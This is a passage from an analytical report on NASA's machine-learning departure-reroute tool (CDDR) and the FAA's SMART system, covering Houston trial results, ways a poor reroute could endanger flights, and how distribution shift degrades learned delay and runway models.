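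Selection would also cause errors in the filed-route predictions, but those errors can't be observed. If they are similar in size to the errors on the other route, and selection caused the whole 4.1-minute gap, the filed-route predictions were about 4.1 minutes too long. The average real saving would then be closer to 4.6 minutes than 8.7. This is a rough estimate, but the published data do not rule it out.

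The same problem affects the 69% chance calculated earlier for the Miami flight, which assumed that the error in its predicted saving averages zero. That may hold for all flights together, but it does not hold for those with unusually large predicted savings. Suppose real savings vary from flight to flight around an average of zero, also with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The best estimate of the real saving is then the predicted saving multiplied by a factor that depends on the two variances:

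Expected real saving = 17 × 10² / (10² + 10²) = 8.5 minutes

The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 7.1 minutes, so the chance that the reroute saves more than 12 minutes falls from 69% to about 31%. A tool could apply this correction before comparing a saving with the RTC, but it would need a good estimate of how much real savings vary.

### Houston

NASA brought the service to Houston to see whether it would scale and adapt to another area, according to NASA's *Digital Information Platform Collaboration*. NASA's *DIP Spotlights #5* reports that the service had completed nearly 12 months of shadow evaluation there by August 2024. The study of that evaluation, published in June 2025, tested whether the learned models behaved on live data as they had in offline training. A November 2024 software release improved the models, so the first year's results may not exactly describe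 what airlines later used.

NASA reports that departure runway predictions for Houston were more than 90% accurate, and that take-off predictions were better than those of the FAA's national flow system at every airport it evaluated. The FAA system may be an easier baseline to beat than the one at Dallas, which was a hand-built model containing detailed knowledge of the airport.

Live use began after an FAA safety panel gave its approval in October 2024. United Airlines approved the tool for its operations centre on 9 January 2025, after its own safety risk assessment, according to NASA's *DIP Spotlights Issue #6*. NASA trained 41 of the airline's coordinators and managers and was briefing local staff on the first reroutes by mid-February.

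For fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, NASA reports 3,870 candidates in Houston and a "62% airline approval rate". It does not say what the 62% is a percentage of. The phrase does not match the procedure, in which airlines request reroutes and air traffic control approves them. There are at least three possible readings:

- Airlines requested 62% of all candidates. That would be about 2,400 flights, and more than three times the 19.6% that airlines requested in the first Dallas trial.
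- Airlines accepted 62% of the candidates that their staff reviewed, and NASA does not say how many they reviewed.
- Air traffic control approved 62% of the airlines' requests. The figure in the first Dallas trial was 36.5%.

None of these readings gives the number of flights that changed route. NASA also states that, over four years in Dallas and Houston, each reroute saved "close to one hour" of delay across all flights. That is about twice the 29.8 minutes that Coupe and Saxena reported for Dallas up to May 2024, and NASA does not explain the difference. If 2,400 Houston flights had each saved an hour, they would have saved 2,400 hours in one year, but NASA projects a saving of only about 1,800 hours a year for ten of the busiest terminal areas combined. Either far fewer flights changed route or the typical saving was much smaller.

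### What the trials recorded about safety

The published results cover prediction accuracy, delay, fuel, emissions, and the number of reroutes that airlines requested and controllers approved, but no safety outcomes. NASA did not report how much fuel the rerouted flights had left on landing, whether any diverted or met storms on the new route, or whether the extra traffic overloaded a controller further along. The FAA panel and United assessed the risks before live use began, so their assessments do not record what happened afterwards.

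The closest thing to a safety record is the list of flights that NASA left out of its first savings analysis. In two cases, air traffic control approved a reroute but never amended the flight plan. In three others, on aircraft without a data link, there were problems changing the route in the flight computer. Coupe and colleagues gave these as reasons for the exclusions and did not describe what happened to the flights.

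## How could a bad recommendation endanger a flight?

The NASA trials measured delay and fuel, so evidence about danger has to come from elsewhere, such as the steps a reroute goes through and incidents in which people changed routes without a learned tool. A wrong prediction can cause harm only if it puts a flight on an unsuitable route or changes its route at a bad moment, and the people who normally catch such mistakes miss it.

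| What goes wrong | Possible harm | Barrier that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Several recommendations send flights into one sector | The controller has too little time for each aircraft | A shared count; sector alerts; a traffic manager's refusal |
| The new route runs into storms | Turbulence, hail, unplanned detours | The dispatcher's weather check; the aircraft's radar |
| The flight leaves with fuel for the old route | A diversion, or a landing with little fuel left | A new fuel calculation; the pilots' check before take-off |
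| Crew and controller hold different routes | The aircraft turns towards other traffic | The crew's check of the flight computer; the controller's radar |
| A late change adds work | Someone misses something more important | A cut-off time; the right to refuse |
| The tool or its data fail at a busy moment | People act on old information, or on none | Warnings about old data; manual procedures; stopping flights |

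None of the incident reports and official studies cited below links an event to a machine-learning tool. This is only mildly reassuring, because CDDR has rerouted few flights, and incident reports typically list the aircraft, the place and the type of error, but not what prompted the reroute.

### Too many flights in one sector

The FAA gives each sector a Monitor Alert Parameter, the number of aircraft above which the agency's flow management system raises an alert. The system predicts how many aircraft will be in the sector each minute and issues alerts for 15-minute intervals (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014, *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors*).

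Under the FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, the parameter marks the number of aircraft at which a sector's efficiency may suffer, so one extra aircraft does not make the sector unsafe. Traffic managers can lower it when storms or broken equipment make a sector harder to work. They must set the system to look at least an hour ahead, and preferably 1.5 to 2.5 hours. After a red alert, they must warn the sector's staff and recommend an action. After a yellow alert, they must do so only if their analysis shows that abnormal conditions will degrade service.

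Late reroutes leave little time for this process. At Dallas, airlines request reroutes a median of 20 minutes before pushback. If a flight then taxis for 20 minutes and reaches a busy sector 20 minutes after take-off, it gets there only an hour after the request.

Suppose a sector can take 15 flights in a given quarter of an hour, and the forecast is 13. Storms have closed the usual fixes, and a tool is used to find another route for each of five flights. For the first, it adds one flight to the forecast, gets 14, and recommends the route through this sector. It does the same for the other four, starting from 13 each time. If all five airlines accept and air traffic control approves, the sector gets 18 flights, three more than it can take. This can happen even if the forecast is accurate and each recommendation is sound on its own.

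A shared count prevents this if the tool updates it after every recommendation:

| Flight | Count before | Count with this flight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 14 | Place reserved |
| B | 14 | 15 | Place reserved |
| C | 15 | 16 | Another route, or no change |
| D | 15 | 16 | Another route, or no change |
| E | 15 | 16 | Another route, or no change |

The tool has to reserve the place when it recommends the route. If it waited for air traffic control's approval, five recommendations made within a few minutes would again all use a count of 13. It also has to release places that nobody uses. If flight A's pilots refuse the new route, the count drops to 14 and flight C can have the place.

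The count is still a forecast. If its error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of two flights, the chance that 16 or more turn up is about 11% when 13 are forecast, 40% when 15 are forecast and 89% when 18 are forecast. A traffic manager who wanted to keep that risk near 10% would therefore admit none of the five.

Everyone who can send flights into the sector also has to use the same count. Airlines can refile their own plans until the lockout, and some have their own routing software. Air Space Intelligence, which built SMART, previously made such software for Alaska Airlines and other carriers, according to NPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). Five airlines using separate tools but the same forecast could easily choose the same route.

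Traffic managers already have ways to assess reroutes together. The national programme for which the FAA introduced Trajectory Option Sets sets a capacity for each constrained area and assigns flights routes or departure times to keep traffic within that limit, according to the FAA's guide. For a line of storms, it can set separate capacities for traffic passing north and south of it. Since January 2011, traffic managers have also had software that shows a proposed reroute's effect on each sector before they issue it, according to the Volpe Center's *Aviation Traffic Flow Management*, a project summary from a US government transport research centre. *Human-In-The-Loop Evaluation of a Multi-Strategy Traffic Management Decision Support Capability* describes a later tool, from the research organisation MITRE and the FAA, that predicts the load from any combination of reroutes and spacing restrictions.

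With CDDR's rate of about four reroutes a month at Dallas, five in one sector within 15 minutes would be very unlikely. The problem is more realistic with SMART, which the FAA launched at three Washington-area airports and, as Broderick reported, had expanded nationwide by November 2026. FAA leaders told NPR that SMART considers all planned airline flights, which should help if it also counts recommendations that people have not yet accepted.

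### Storms and fuel

Youlton and colleagues point out that CDDR predicts its largest savings during severe weather. Its most attractive recommendations therefore tend to appear on the days when its failure to consider weather further along the route matters most.

The dispatcher should notice a storm across the new route. If the dispatcher misses it, the pilots can see it on the aircraft's radar and ask to fly around it, but the controller may have to refuse if other aircraft are in the way. *Flightcrew Human Factors in Message Complexity and Clearance Negotiation* (Cardosi and Lennertz, 2022) reviewed more than 4,000 reports that air traffic facilities filed about oceanic and en route flights. In one case, a crew asked to deviate to the right, the controller refused because of traffic, and the aircraft turned right anyway. In another, a crew wanted to climb away from bad weather and was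 also refused because of traffic. The crew later changed altitude without a clearance, reporting moderate to severe turbulence. A reroute that sends a flight towards a storm through a crowded sector could create the same conflict.

A longer route also needs more fuel. In the Miami example, the southern route takes nine minutes longer. US rules require a domestic airline flight to carry enough fuel for 45 minutes of flying beyond its destination and any required alternate airport. If nobody recalculated the fuel and the flight carried no extra, the nine minutes would come out of that reserve.

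That would rarely be dangerous on its own. But if the flight also needed a 15-minute detour around a storm and circled for 20 minutes near Miami, it would have used 44 of the 45 minutes. The crew would normally divert well before then.

A wrong delay prediction can also waste fuel on the ground. If the tool predicts a 23-minute taxi and the aircraft takes 40 minutes, the engines run for 17 minutes longer than planned. The pilots should compare the remaining fuel with the minimum for take-off and return to the stand if it is too low.

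The dispatcher's recalculation is the main safeguard in both cases. The FAA's *Flight Plan Discrepancies and Amendment Filing Procedures* (2014), a notice to airlines, includes an example in which a dispatcher changes both route and fuel 20 minutes before departure but does not tell air traffic control, so the crew and the controller end up with different routes.

### Crew and controller on different routes

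Of the six paths, this one is the best supported by recorded incidents. In 2022, twenty aircraft leaving Teterboro, a business-jet airport in New Jersey, flew into the corridor used by arrivals at nearby Newark. Teterboro's controllers had to spot the error quickly and coordinate with New York's radar controllers to turn each aircraft away from the traffic.

The FAA's 2023 safety alert, *Recommended Procedures for Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*, gives the probable cause of errors in flying revised routes that controllers had sent by data link. The crews could load most of a new route with a single command, but they had to re-enter the departure procedure, the published path out of the airport, by hand. According to Cardosi and Lennertz, crews must do this even when the departure procedure has not changed. If they forget, the aircraft may fly directly to a point further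 along the route.

The same kind of mistake could happen with CDDR's reroutes, because many of them reach the crew as late changes by data link. The higher approval rate for aircraft with a data link at Dallas saved controllers time, but it also made more reroutes depend on crews loading a message correctly.

Cardosi and Lennertz also analysed 85 pilot reports, submitted between 2016 and 2021, about data-link flights that left their assigned altitude or route. Several crews compared the old and new clearances but missed the difference. In one case, both pilots overlooked a dot between two names and thought the clearance sent them directly from one point to the other. International guidance tells each pilot to read such messages silently before discussing them, so that one pilot's misreading does not influence the other. A 2015 review of seven airlines found that only one required this. Errors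 with departure clearances became less common as pilots gained experience, but nobody has data on how often crews load these messages wrongly.

The problem predates the current data link. In *Confusion in Using Pre-Departure Clearances* (1996), a NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System bulletin based on voluntary reports, a controller wrote that crews missed amended routes several times per shift, and that the controller had many times needed to give them "some very big turns to achieve separation".

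A mismatch can also start at the airline. In July 2014, controllers noticed that a Boeing 777 that had left New York hours earlier was not on its planned route. They had cleared it according to the latest flight plan, but the airline had given the pilots a route from an earlier one. The FAA warned that such discrepancies could lead to a loss of separation. The two Dallas reroutes that air traffic control approved without amending the flight plan could have caused a similar mismatch if the crews had loaded the new routes.

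The barriers include a radio call and the crew's own checks. With the older text-based clearances, crews can expect a call if the route changes after they receive the message, according to *Pre-Departure Clearance (PDC)*. The format of the message can also help. The message behind the Teterboro incidents got a new format in February 2025, according to the Data Communications Implementation Team's *NAS Data Communications Guide* (2025), but the guide gives no figures on whether errors fell.

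OPSGROUP, an organisation for flight crews and other operations staff, reports 475 lateral errors over the North Atlantic in 2025, up 71% in a year. It warns that crews still misread this type of message. The figure covers lateral errors from all causes on ocean flights, so it does not show whether the new format works for departures.

Crews can enter any reroute incorrectly in the flight computer, however useful the reroute is. A tool that overestimates savings therefore adds chances for this mistake without enough benefit to justify them. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a joint government and industry group, recommends action on pre-departure route changes and says this would reduce risks including midair collisions.

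### Extra work at a bad moment

A spoken reroute took four or five minutes in the Dallas trial, so twelve in an hour would occupy one controller for 48 to 60 minutes. Sending all twelve by data link would take about 12 minutes.

The pilots also need time to enter and brief the new clearance. *ATC Clearance Delivery*, a guide, suggests allowing at least 10 minutes for this before the aircraft moves. A request made 20 minutes before pushback leaves that much time only if air traffic control, the dispatcher and the pilots all agree within 10 minutes. Some requests in Youlton and colleagues' data came after pushback, up to 63 minutes later, when the crew may have to change the route while taxiing.

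A new route can also mean a different runway. The NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's *Late Clearance Changes* (2020) includes a report from the captain of a Boeing 767 whose runway changed during the taxi. The first officer reprogrammed the flight computer while taxiing, and both pilots misread the flap indicator during their checklist. A warning sounded when the captain applied take-off power. The captain moved the flap lever into place and continued, but later wrote that the right response would have been to stop. According to the bulletin, a late change is rarely the only cause of an incident, but it creates new tasks that compete with the crew's existing ones.

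The main safeguard is that busy people can reject a recommendation. The low approval rate in the first Dallas trial reduced the minutes saved, but it may also have protected controllers from extra work. Rejecting a recommendation still takes some attention, so a tool that sends many poor ones adds to the workload. A cut-off time after which the tool stops proposing changes would protect both crews and controllers.

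### When the data stop

On 21 September 2026, the day the FAA launched SMART, a communications circuit failed for unrelated reasons at the Philadelphia radar facility, which also handles Newark's traffic. The FAA tried to switch to a backup line but found that a construction crew in New Jersey had cut it.

The FAA stopped arrivals at New York's three main airports, Philadelphia, Boston and two smaller airports, and the problems lasted about eight hours. *Thousands of US flights snarled before FAA resolves telecom problem* (Shepardson, 2026) reports about 7,000 delayed or cancelled flights and more than 100 diversions. Boston stopped accepting flights because of traffic spilling over from elsewhere, and Washington's Reagan National halted flights for more than an hour because of traffic volume.

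A planning tool is most useful on a day like this, when thousands of flights need a new plan, but the failure that disrupts the flights can also cut off the tool's data. *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) reports that SMART combines 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. A backup circuit may not keep such data flowing, since the main circuit and its backup were both out of action that day.

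Old data that look current are more dangerous than a tool that goes blank, because a blank screen tells traffic managers that they have to return to telephone calls and manual planning. Suppose Newark stops accepting arrivals but the tool keeps using the airport's last reported rate of 40 arrivals an hour. It might then recommend that flights leave for Newark, or take routes through airspace that is filling up with diverted aircraft.

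To prevent this, the display should show how old each data stream is, and the tool should withdraw any recommendation that depends on a missing stream. Staff also need practice working without the tool. The last resort is to stop flights, as the FAA did that day. That works, but aircraft already in the air still need somewhere to land, and each diversion uses fuel and adds traffic at another airport.

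### Do controllers make the danger small?

Dave Riley, a former FAA controller, told NPR that he was not worried about SMART going rogue, because human controllers would still keep aircraft apart. They can also ignore its recommendations. The FAA describes SMART as a way to reduce congestion and conflicts before they happen, which would make controllers' jobs easier. This is plausible, since moving a flight to another route an hour ahead takes less effort than turning it in a crowded sector.

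Riley's argument holds best for a single aircraft on the wrong route, as at Teterboro, where controllers noticed the aircraft and arranged the turns. The argument also largely holds for a poor route recommendation on a quiet day, when a controller has time to deal with the extra aircraft.

Controllers are less able to keep aircraft apart when a recommendation adds to their workload. On 29 January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National, killing 67 people. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists a badly placed helicopter route and overreliance on pilots keeping themselves apart by sight among the main causes. It also cites the high workload of a controller position that combined helicopter and airport traffic. A contributing factor was an unsustainable arrival rate, which had strained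 the tower's staff and degraded safety over time. The report does not cite a reroute or a machine-learning tool, but its findings show that controllers' ability to separate aircraft depends partly on how much traffic others send them.

The same findings support the FAA's case for better planning. The NTSB recommended that the FAA reassess the airport's arrival rate and make full use of a system that schedules traffic by time. A tool could therefore improve safety by keeping sectors below their limits, but overfilling them would weaken the barrier that Riley relies on.

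Separation does not keep aircraft out of storms. It also does not solve the fuel problem, because controllers do not routinely know how much fuel each aircraft has. A data failure can also affect controllers. According to Shepardson, a telecommunications outage in 2025 disrupted communications and radar displays at the Philadelphia facility. If a similar failure also cut off the planning tool's data, controllers would be less able to correct the tool's mistakes.

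It is still uncertain whether SMART reduces controllers' workload in practice. When SMART launched, the controllers' union told NPR that it had not been involved in designing, testing or implementing the tool and could not say how it would affect its members.

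## What happens when traffic or weather differs from the training data?

A model's test score measures its accuracy on days like those in the test data. Airlines and traffic managers will also use the tool on days with new schedules, closed runways or storms worse than any in its records. It will still produce recommendations in the usual format on those days, even though the test score doesn't measure their accuracy.

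Distribution shift is a central challenge for learned forecasts of airport capacity, according to *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management* (2025). It matters for safety partly because it can make many predictions wrong in the same direction at once. At Dallas/Fort Worth, errors in predicted take-off times had a standard deviation of 6.3 minutes. If the errors are independent, the average error over ten flights has a standard deviation of 6.3 / √10, or about 2 minutes, because early and late errors partly cancel out. But if a shift makes every prediction five minutes too early, the average is also five minutes too early, however many flights are included. Forecasts of how many flights will be in a sector at the same time depend on errors cancelling out.

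### Changes in the inputs and in the outcome

Let x stand for a model's inputs and y for the outcome it predicts. For a model of taxi times, x might include the parking stand, the runway and the weather, and y is the number of minutes the aircraft takes. P(x) describes how often each combination of inputs occurs, and P(y | x) describes how likely each taxi time is for given inputs. Their product is the probability of seeing those inputs and that outcome together:

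P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x)

The distribution of inputs, P(x), can change, and so can the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(y | x). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of educational software, gives the standard names. A change in P(x) alone is called covariate shift, and a change in P(y | x) is called concept drift.

| Case | What changes | Likely result |
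|---|---|---|
| Storms are worse than any in the training data | P(x) | The model has no similar examples to draw on |
| An airline packs its departures into shorter rushes | P(x) | The model meets traffic levels it has rarely seen |
| The tower assigns a departure fix to a different runway | P(y \| x) | The model predicts the old runway |
| A facility changes how it writes its restrictions | P(x), as the model receives it | The tool misses restrictions that are in force |

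A model can stay accurate under a covariate shift if its training data included enough examples of the conditions that have become common. It does badly when the conditions are new. CDDR's learned models consist of decision trees, which cannot extrapolate. For example, if a tree predicts landing times partly from wind speed and its highest wind-speed threshold is 35 knots, it will predict the same landing time for a 70-knot wind as for a 36-knot one when the other inputs are the same.

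*Drift Happens* (2026) describes concept drift, in which the same inputs can have different correct answers at different times. Even a large set of old examples can therefore mislead a model. Dallas Love Field had only one runway in use for most of NASA's 2022 trial because of construction. A model trained on the previous year's data, with no information about the closure, would have kept assigning flights to the closed runway, while one trained only on the construction months would have kept avoiding that runway after it reopened.

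A changed data feed can mislead a model even if the traffic stays the same. In *Extrapolating the Sustainability Benefits of Collaborative Digital Departure Reroute*, Zelinski, Arneson and colleagues (2025) planned to use the FAA's log of traffic restrictions to estimate how CDDR would perform elsewhere. They dropped the plan because facilities used different terms, entered restrictions late or recorded them in a different place. Some restrictions were missing because staff had been too busy to enter them, so a tool that relies on this log may have the least complete data when traffic is hardest to manage.

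Concept drift can also come from something the model does not receive as an input. Call this missing factor z. The relation that the model learns is an average over the values of z:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

Suppose departures wait 20 minutes when a facility has enough controllers and 35 minutes when it is short-staffed. If 5% of the training hours were short-staffed, the model will predict 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 35, or about 21 minutes. If half of all hours then become short-staffed, the average wait rises to 27.5 minutes. The prediction is nearly seven minutes too low, even though the wait at each staffing level hasn't changed.

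### The flight cuts of November 2025

Traffic differed from its usual patterns on a large scale during the US government shutdown in autumn 2025, when controllers worked without pay for over a month and staffing became unpredictable. The FAA ordered airlines to cut domestic flights at 40 airports, including Dallas/Fort Worth and Love Field, according to Community Impact's *FAA lifts flight restrictions at Love Field, Dallas Fort Worth International Airport* (2025). House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025) called the decision unprecedented and questioned why it took effect only 48 hours after the announcement.

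The FAA's flight cuts began at 4% on 7 November and rose to 6% on 11 November, according to *FAA to Terminate Order Restricting Air Carrier Operations at 40 Airports*, a notice from the American Association of Airport Executives. The FAA had planned to raise the cuts to 10%. But staffing began to recover, so it held them at 6% and then reduced them to 3%, according to its *Cancellation of Emergency Order*. The cuts ended on 17 November.

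The change in traffic was probably easy for a learned model to handle. In the earlier example of 40 eastbound departures in an hour, a 6% cut removes two or three flights, and the training data would contain many hours with 37 or 38.

The staffing shortage could have had a larger effect. If a short-staffed facility increases the required spacing at the fix from 20 miles to 30, the fix can take 10 aircraft an hour instead of 15. With 38 flights due, 28 are still waiting at the end of the hour instead of 23. If the facility enters the new spacing in the FAA's system, CDDR's scheduler will use it. If controllers instead release aircraft more slowly without entering a restriction, CDDR cannot detect this, because the inputs that Coupe and colleagues describe include weather and restrictions but not staffing. SMART does receive staffing data, according to Klawans.

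NASA's published figures for live use in Houston end in September 2025, so they do not show how CDDR coped with the shortage.

### How much accuracy do delay models lose?

To measure the effect of time, *Aeolus* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models that predict whether a US flight will arrive late in two ways, using 287,845 flights from the first half of June 2024. One test divided the flights at random into training and test data, and the other used the earlier days for training and the later days for testing.

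Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen late flight a higher score than a randomly chosen punctual one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. All seven models did worse on the later days. Their average AUC was 0.639 with the random division and 0.582 with the division by date, so they lost about 40% of their advantage over guessing.

Changing conditions explain only part of the drop. A random division puts flights from the same days in both the training and test data, so a model can learn that a particular day was bad and use this on the test flights. A tool in live use does not have that advantage. The later test period also covered only about three days of weather, and another three days might have given a different result. Still, the comparison shows that a developer who divides flights at random can greatly overestimate how well a model will predict tomorrow's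 delays.

Xu and colleagues also trained three models on flights from March to August 2020, then trained them again on July and August alone, and tested both versions on September and October. Leaving out March to June, when traffic had collapsed during the pandemic, improved the predictions, raising AUCs by 0.010 to 0.023.

*Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (Baranovski, 2026) describes a case where preferring the newest data fails. Using US flights from 2010 to 2025, Baranovski compared five simple models of arrival delay, each based on a single fact about the flight, such as its airline, departure hour or day of the week. Baranovski trained every model on the most recent five months and examined how to choose between them.

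Departure hour was the best predictor in 137 of 186 months. In the others, another predictor was slightly better, usually for only a month or two. With 2,000 flights a month, choosing the predictor with the best average performance over the whole record selected departure hour every time. Choosing the one that had done best in the latest month gave worse results in every calendar month from December to June. It helped only in September and October, just after departure hour loses its summer lead. Giving more weight to the same calendar month in earlier years did no better than a plain average.

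Baranovski's theory helps explain this. It measures the difference between two periods by their total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two periods give to any event. If no error can exceed M minutes, a model's average error in the two periods can differ by at most M times this distance. With a limit of 60 minutes and a distance of 0.1, for example, the difference is at most six minutes. The theory then assumes that the distance between periods t and t′ has a limit of the form:

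d(t, t′) ≤ L |t − t′|^α

L sets the overall size of the drift, and α sets how much it grows with time. If α is 1, the limit is twelve times as large for a gap of twelve months as for a gap of one. If α is close to 0, the two limits are almost equal, so last month's data are hardly a better guide than last year's. Flight delays behaved as if α were close to 0.

Baranovski's models are far simpler than CDDR's, and the result concerns which model to choose rather than how often to retrain it. Still, it is a reason not to adjust a model after every bad month. A permanent change, such as a new runway procedure, makes old data misleading, but a model adjusted to a month of unusual storms may do worse when ordinary weather returns. Developers therefore need to know why accuracy fell before they decide how to respond.

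### Predicting requests at Dallas

Youlton and colleagues developed their quality score for CDDR's candidate flights on one part of the year and tested it on another. Their records ran from 28 April 2022 to 27 March 2023. They removed 11 candidates with missing values and 68 with extreme values, which left 927, including the 107 that airlines requested.

| | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
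| Dates | 28 April to 16 September 2022 | 17 September 2022 to 27 March 2023 |
| Candidates | 536 | 391 |
| Requested by airlines | 63 (11.8%) | 44 (11.3%) |
| Slope with equal weights | 0.11 | −0.98 |
| Slope with the best weights | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| R² with the best weights | 0.91 | 0.22 |

The score used six facts about each flight:

- how long it had been a candidate
- its predicted saving at take-off
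- its predicted saving on arrival
- the predicted saving for the airline's later flights
- whether the aircraft had a data link
- the probability that the saving would exceed the RTC

Youlton and colleagues put the facts on a common scale, took their weighted sum and rescaled the resulting scores to run from 0 to 1. Each slope is that of a line relating score to the share of flights requested across ten groups, and R² is the proportion of the variation between groups that the line accounts for.

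With equal weights, the line fitted to the training data rose by 11 percentage points from the lowest score to the highest. A new line fitted to the test data fell by 98 points, so higher scores went with fewer requests. The best weights did better on the test data. A new line fitted to that data had a slope of 0.16 and an R² of 0.45, while the unchanged training line had an R² of 0.22.

#### Small samples

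The reversal with equal weights could have come from very few flights, because the method appears to count each group equally, regardless of size. The published errors imply that airlines requested about three-quarters or more of the flights in at least one test group. They requested only 11% overall, so that group was probably tiny.

Chance also explains much of the fall in R². Suppose the 536 training flights had fallen evenly into ten groups of about 54. Even if the true relation were a straight line, random variation in the number of requests would typically leave a total squared error of:

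8 × 0.1175 × 0.8825 / 53.6 ≈ 0.015

The calculation of the error expected from chance uses 8, the number of groups minus the two numbers that define a line, and 0.1175, the share of flights requested. The best weights left an error of only 0.0034, less than a quarter of what chance would normally produce. Youlton and colleagues had tried nearly 1.8 million combinations and had probably found weights that fitted the noise. For the test data, the same calculation gives an expected error of about 0.020, and the new line left an error of 0.027, which is not much more.

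The R² of 0.22 may be too high. The search produced two promising sets of weights, one of which gave opposite trends in the training and test data. Youlton and colleagues chose the other because it did reasonably well on the test data, so the test flights were no longer an independent check.

#### A change of season

The share of flights for which airlines requested reroutes barely changed between the two periods, which is evidence against label shift (a change in how often each outcome occurs, written P(y)). Concept drift is still possible, because airlines could request reroutes just as often but for different reasons.

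To test for a seasonal effect, researchers could train the score on randomly chosen weeks from the whole year and test it on the remaining weeks. If R² still fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, the season could not be the main cause.

#### Missing weather

The best weights were 1 for the saving at take-off and −1 for the saving on arrival. The difference between these savings is the extra flying time, so reroutes that took longer to fly tended to score higher, which is a strange way to identify a good reroute.

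Airlines had filed a long route for many of the candidate flights, and CDDR proposed the shorter, usual one. Zelinski and colleagues suggest that airlines may have declined because a storm, which CDDR did not take into account, was blocking the usual route. Extra flying time would then be a proxy for the missing weather information.

If so, the score depends on how often storms cause the detours. Suppose airlines request 30% of the shorter routes when the weather further along (the missing z in the formula above) is clear and 2% when a storm is in the way. If storms block half of these routes in summer and a tenth in winter, airlines will request 16% of them in summer and about 27% in winter, even though the six facts are the same.

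Small samples and the long search are probably enough to explain most of the fall in R². Missing weather data may also have contributed, and a change of season would worsen its effect, but the study cannot separate these causes.

#### A classifier that mostly answered no

Youlton and colleagues trained a random forest to predict requests. It was 88% accurate on the test flights, while predicting "not requested" for every flight would have been 89% accurate.

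The forest did find some requests, though. Youlton and colleagues also report a macro F1 score of 61%, while always answering "not requested" would score only 47%. F1 for requests combines the share of predicted requests that were real with the share of real requests that the model found. Macro F1 averages this with the same measure for flights that airlines did not request. The two published figures together imply that the forest found about nine of the 44 requests and raised about twelve false alarms, so roughly four in ten of its predicted requests were right, compared with one in nine for flights picked at random.

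The model could perform worse in live use, partly because it was the best of about 30 combinations of model and training method that Youlton and colleagues compared on the same test flights. The data also contain a clue about which flights the airline requested, which a live tool would not have because nobody knows the requests in advance. For requested flights, the three predicted savings and the probability of exceeding the RTC are as of the airline's last request, typically about 20 minutes before pushback, while for all other flights they are as of pushback.

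### Moving from Dallas to other airports

Using a model at a new airport also causes a distribution shift, because the runways, routes and weather differ from those in the training data. Churchill, Coupe and Jung (2021), in *Predicting Arrival and Departure Runway Assignments with Machine Learning*, dealt with this by using a repeatable method to train models for nine US airports. Engineers could reuse the method to train a model for another airport on local data.

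Another option is to train one model on many airports. *DESCENT* (2026) describes a model that predicts how aircraft will move on the ground over the next 50 seconds. One version trained on ten airports was nearly as accurate as ten models each trained on one airport, and it did better than the single-airport models at New York's JFK and at New Orleans. It lost the most accuracy at Anchorage and Los Angeles, where operations are unusual. Because the training data included all ten airports, the result does not show how the model would perform at an airport it was not trained on.

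Zelinski and colleagues tried to estimate what CDDR would save in ten of the busiest terminal areas, using data from Dallas alone for the year beginning 1 May 2022. CDDR listed 1,188 candidates that year, of which airlines requested 115 and air traffic control approved 59. Because the approvals fell on only 8% of days, the team could not train a model on them and predicted the number of candidates instead. The model therefore learned to predict CDDR's output, including any candidates listed by mistake.

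The team also removed three days with extremely high numbers of candidates, none of which led to an approved reroute. They used an approval rate of 5.8%, although 59 approvals out of 1,188 candidates is 5.0%. If the removal explains the difference, those three days had about 170 candidates, or one in seven of the year's total. Removing them made the data easier to fit but also removed the conditions most like an emergency.

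Predicting the daily number of candidates worked poorly, so the team predicted weekly numbers. They started with 63 measures of delay, weather and available routes, and trained a model made of decision trees. As a check, they built a much simpler model from a single daily count of flights that departed in an hour with moderate or severe thunderstorms and had a taxi delay longer than the extra flying time on another route. They multiplied this count by 0.083 to predict the number of candidates.

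Dallas averaged only about 20 candidates a week. The learned model's typical error was about 13 candidates a week, and the simple model's was 14.5. Both models tended to predict too few candidates in busy weeks.

The team then applied both models to all ten areas, including Dallas:

| Reroutes counted | Flights a year | Net delay saved (hours) | Net fuel saved (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every candidate | 8,458–10,526 | 1,632–1,956 | 4.2–4.9 million |
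| Those airlines would request | 939–1,169 | 181–217 | 462,000–542,000 |
| Those controllers would approve | 491–610 | 95–113 | 241,000–283,000 |

The simple model gives the lower number in each range. NASA projects a saving of about 1,800 hours a year for these areas, which is the midpoint of the first row. This corresponds to airlines requesting every candidate and controllers approving them all. At the approval rate in Dallas, the saving would be about 100 hours.

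#### What agreement between two models can prove

The two models' totals for the ten areas differ by about 20%, and Zelinski and colleagues say that the similar trends build some confidence. But the learned model predicted about twice as many candidates as the simple one for Chicago, Atlanta and Denver, and about half as many for Miami. The team noted that the first three areas, like Dallas, have routes leaving in four main directions. Miami had by far the largest share of flights affected by thunderstorms.

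Because the models disagree by a factor of two in these places, at least one of them must be badly wrong there. Where they agree, both could still be wrong. Each prediction is the true number plus an error that the two models share and an error of its own. Subtracting one prediction from the other removes the truth and the shared error:

Prediction A − prediction B = A's own error − B's own error

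Suppose traffic managers in Charlotte reopen closed fixes much sooner than those in Dallas, so that Charlotte has half as many opportunities for a reroute. Both models were trained on data from Dallas, so both would predict twice as many candidates as Charlotte really has, and their predictions would match perfectly. Such a match can show that the result does not depend much on the type of model, but not that Dallas is a good guide to other places.

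To estimate the savings, the team also applied the Dallas estimate of the benefit to other flights, and the same shares of requests and approvals, to all ten areas. They assumed that each flight had filed the shortest route. That assumption was wrong even at Dallas, where most candidates would have switched to a shorter route. The fuel savings estimated from the Dallas records were about twice what the models predicted.

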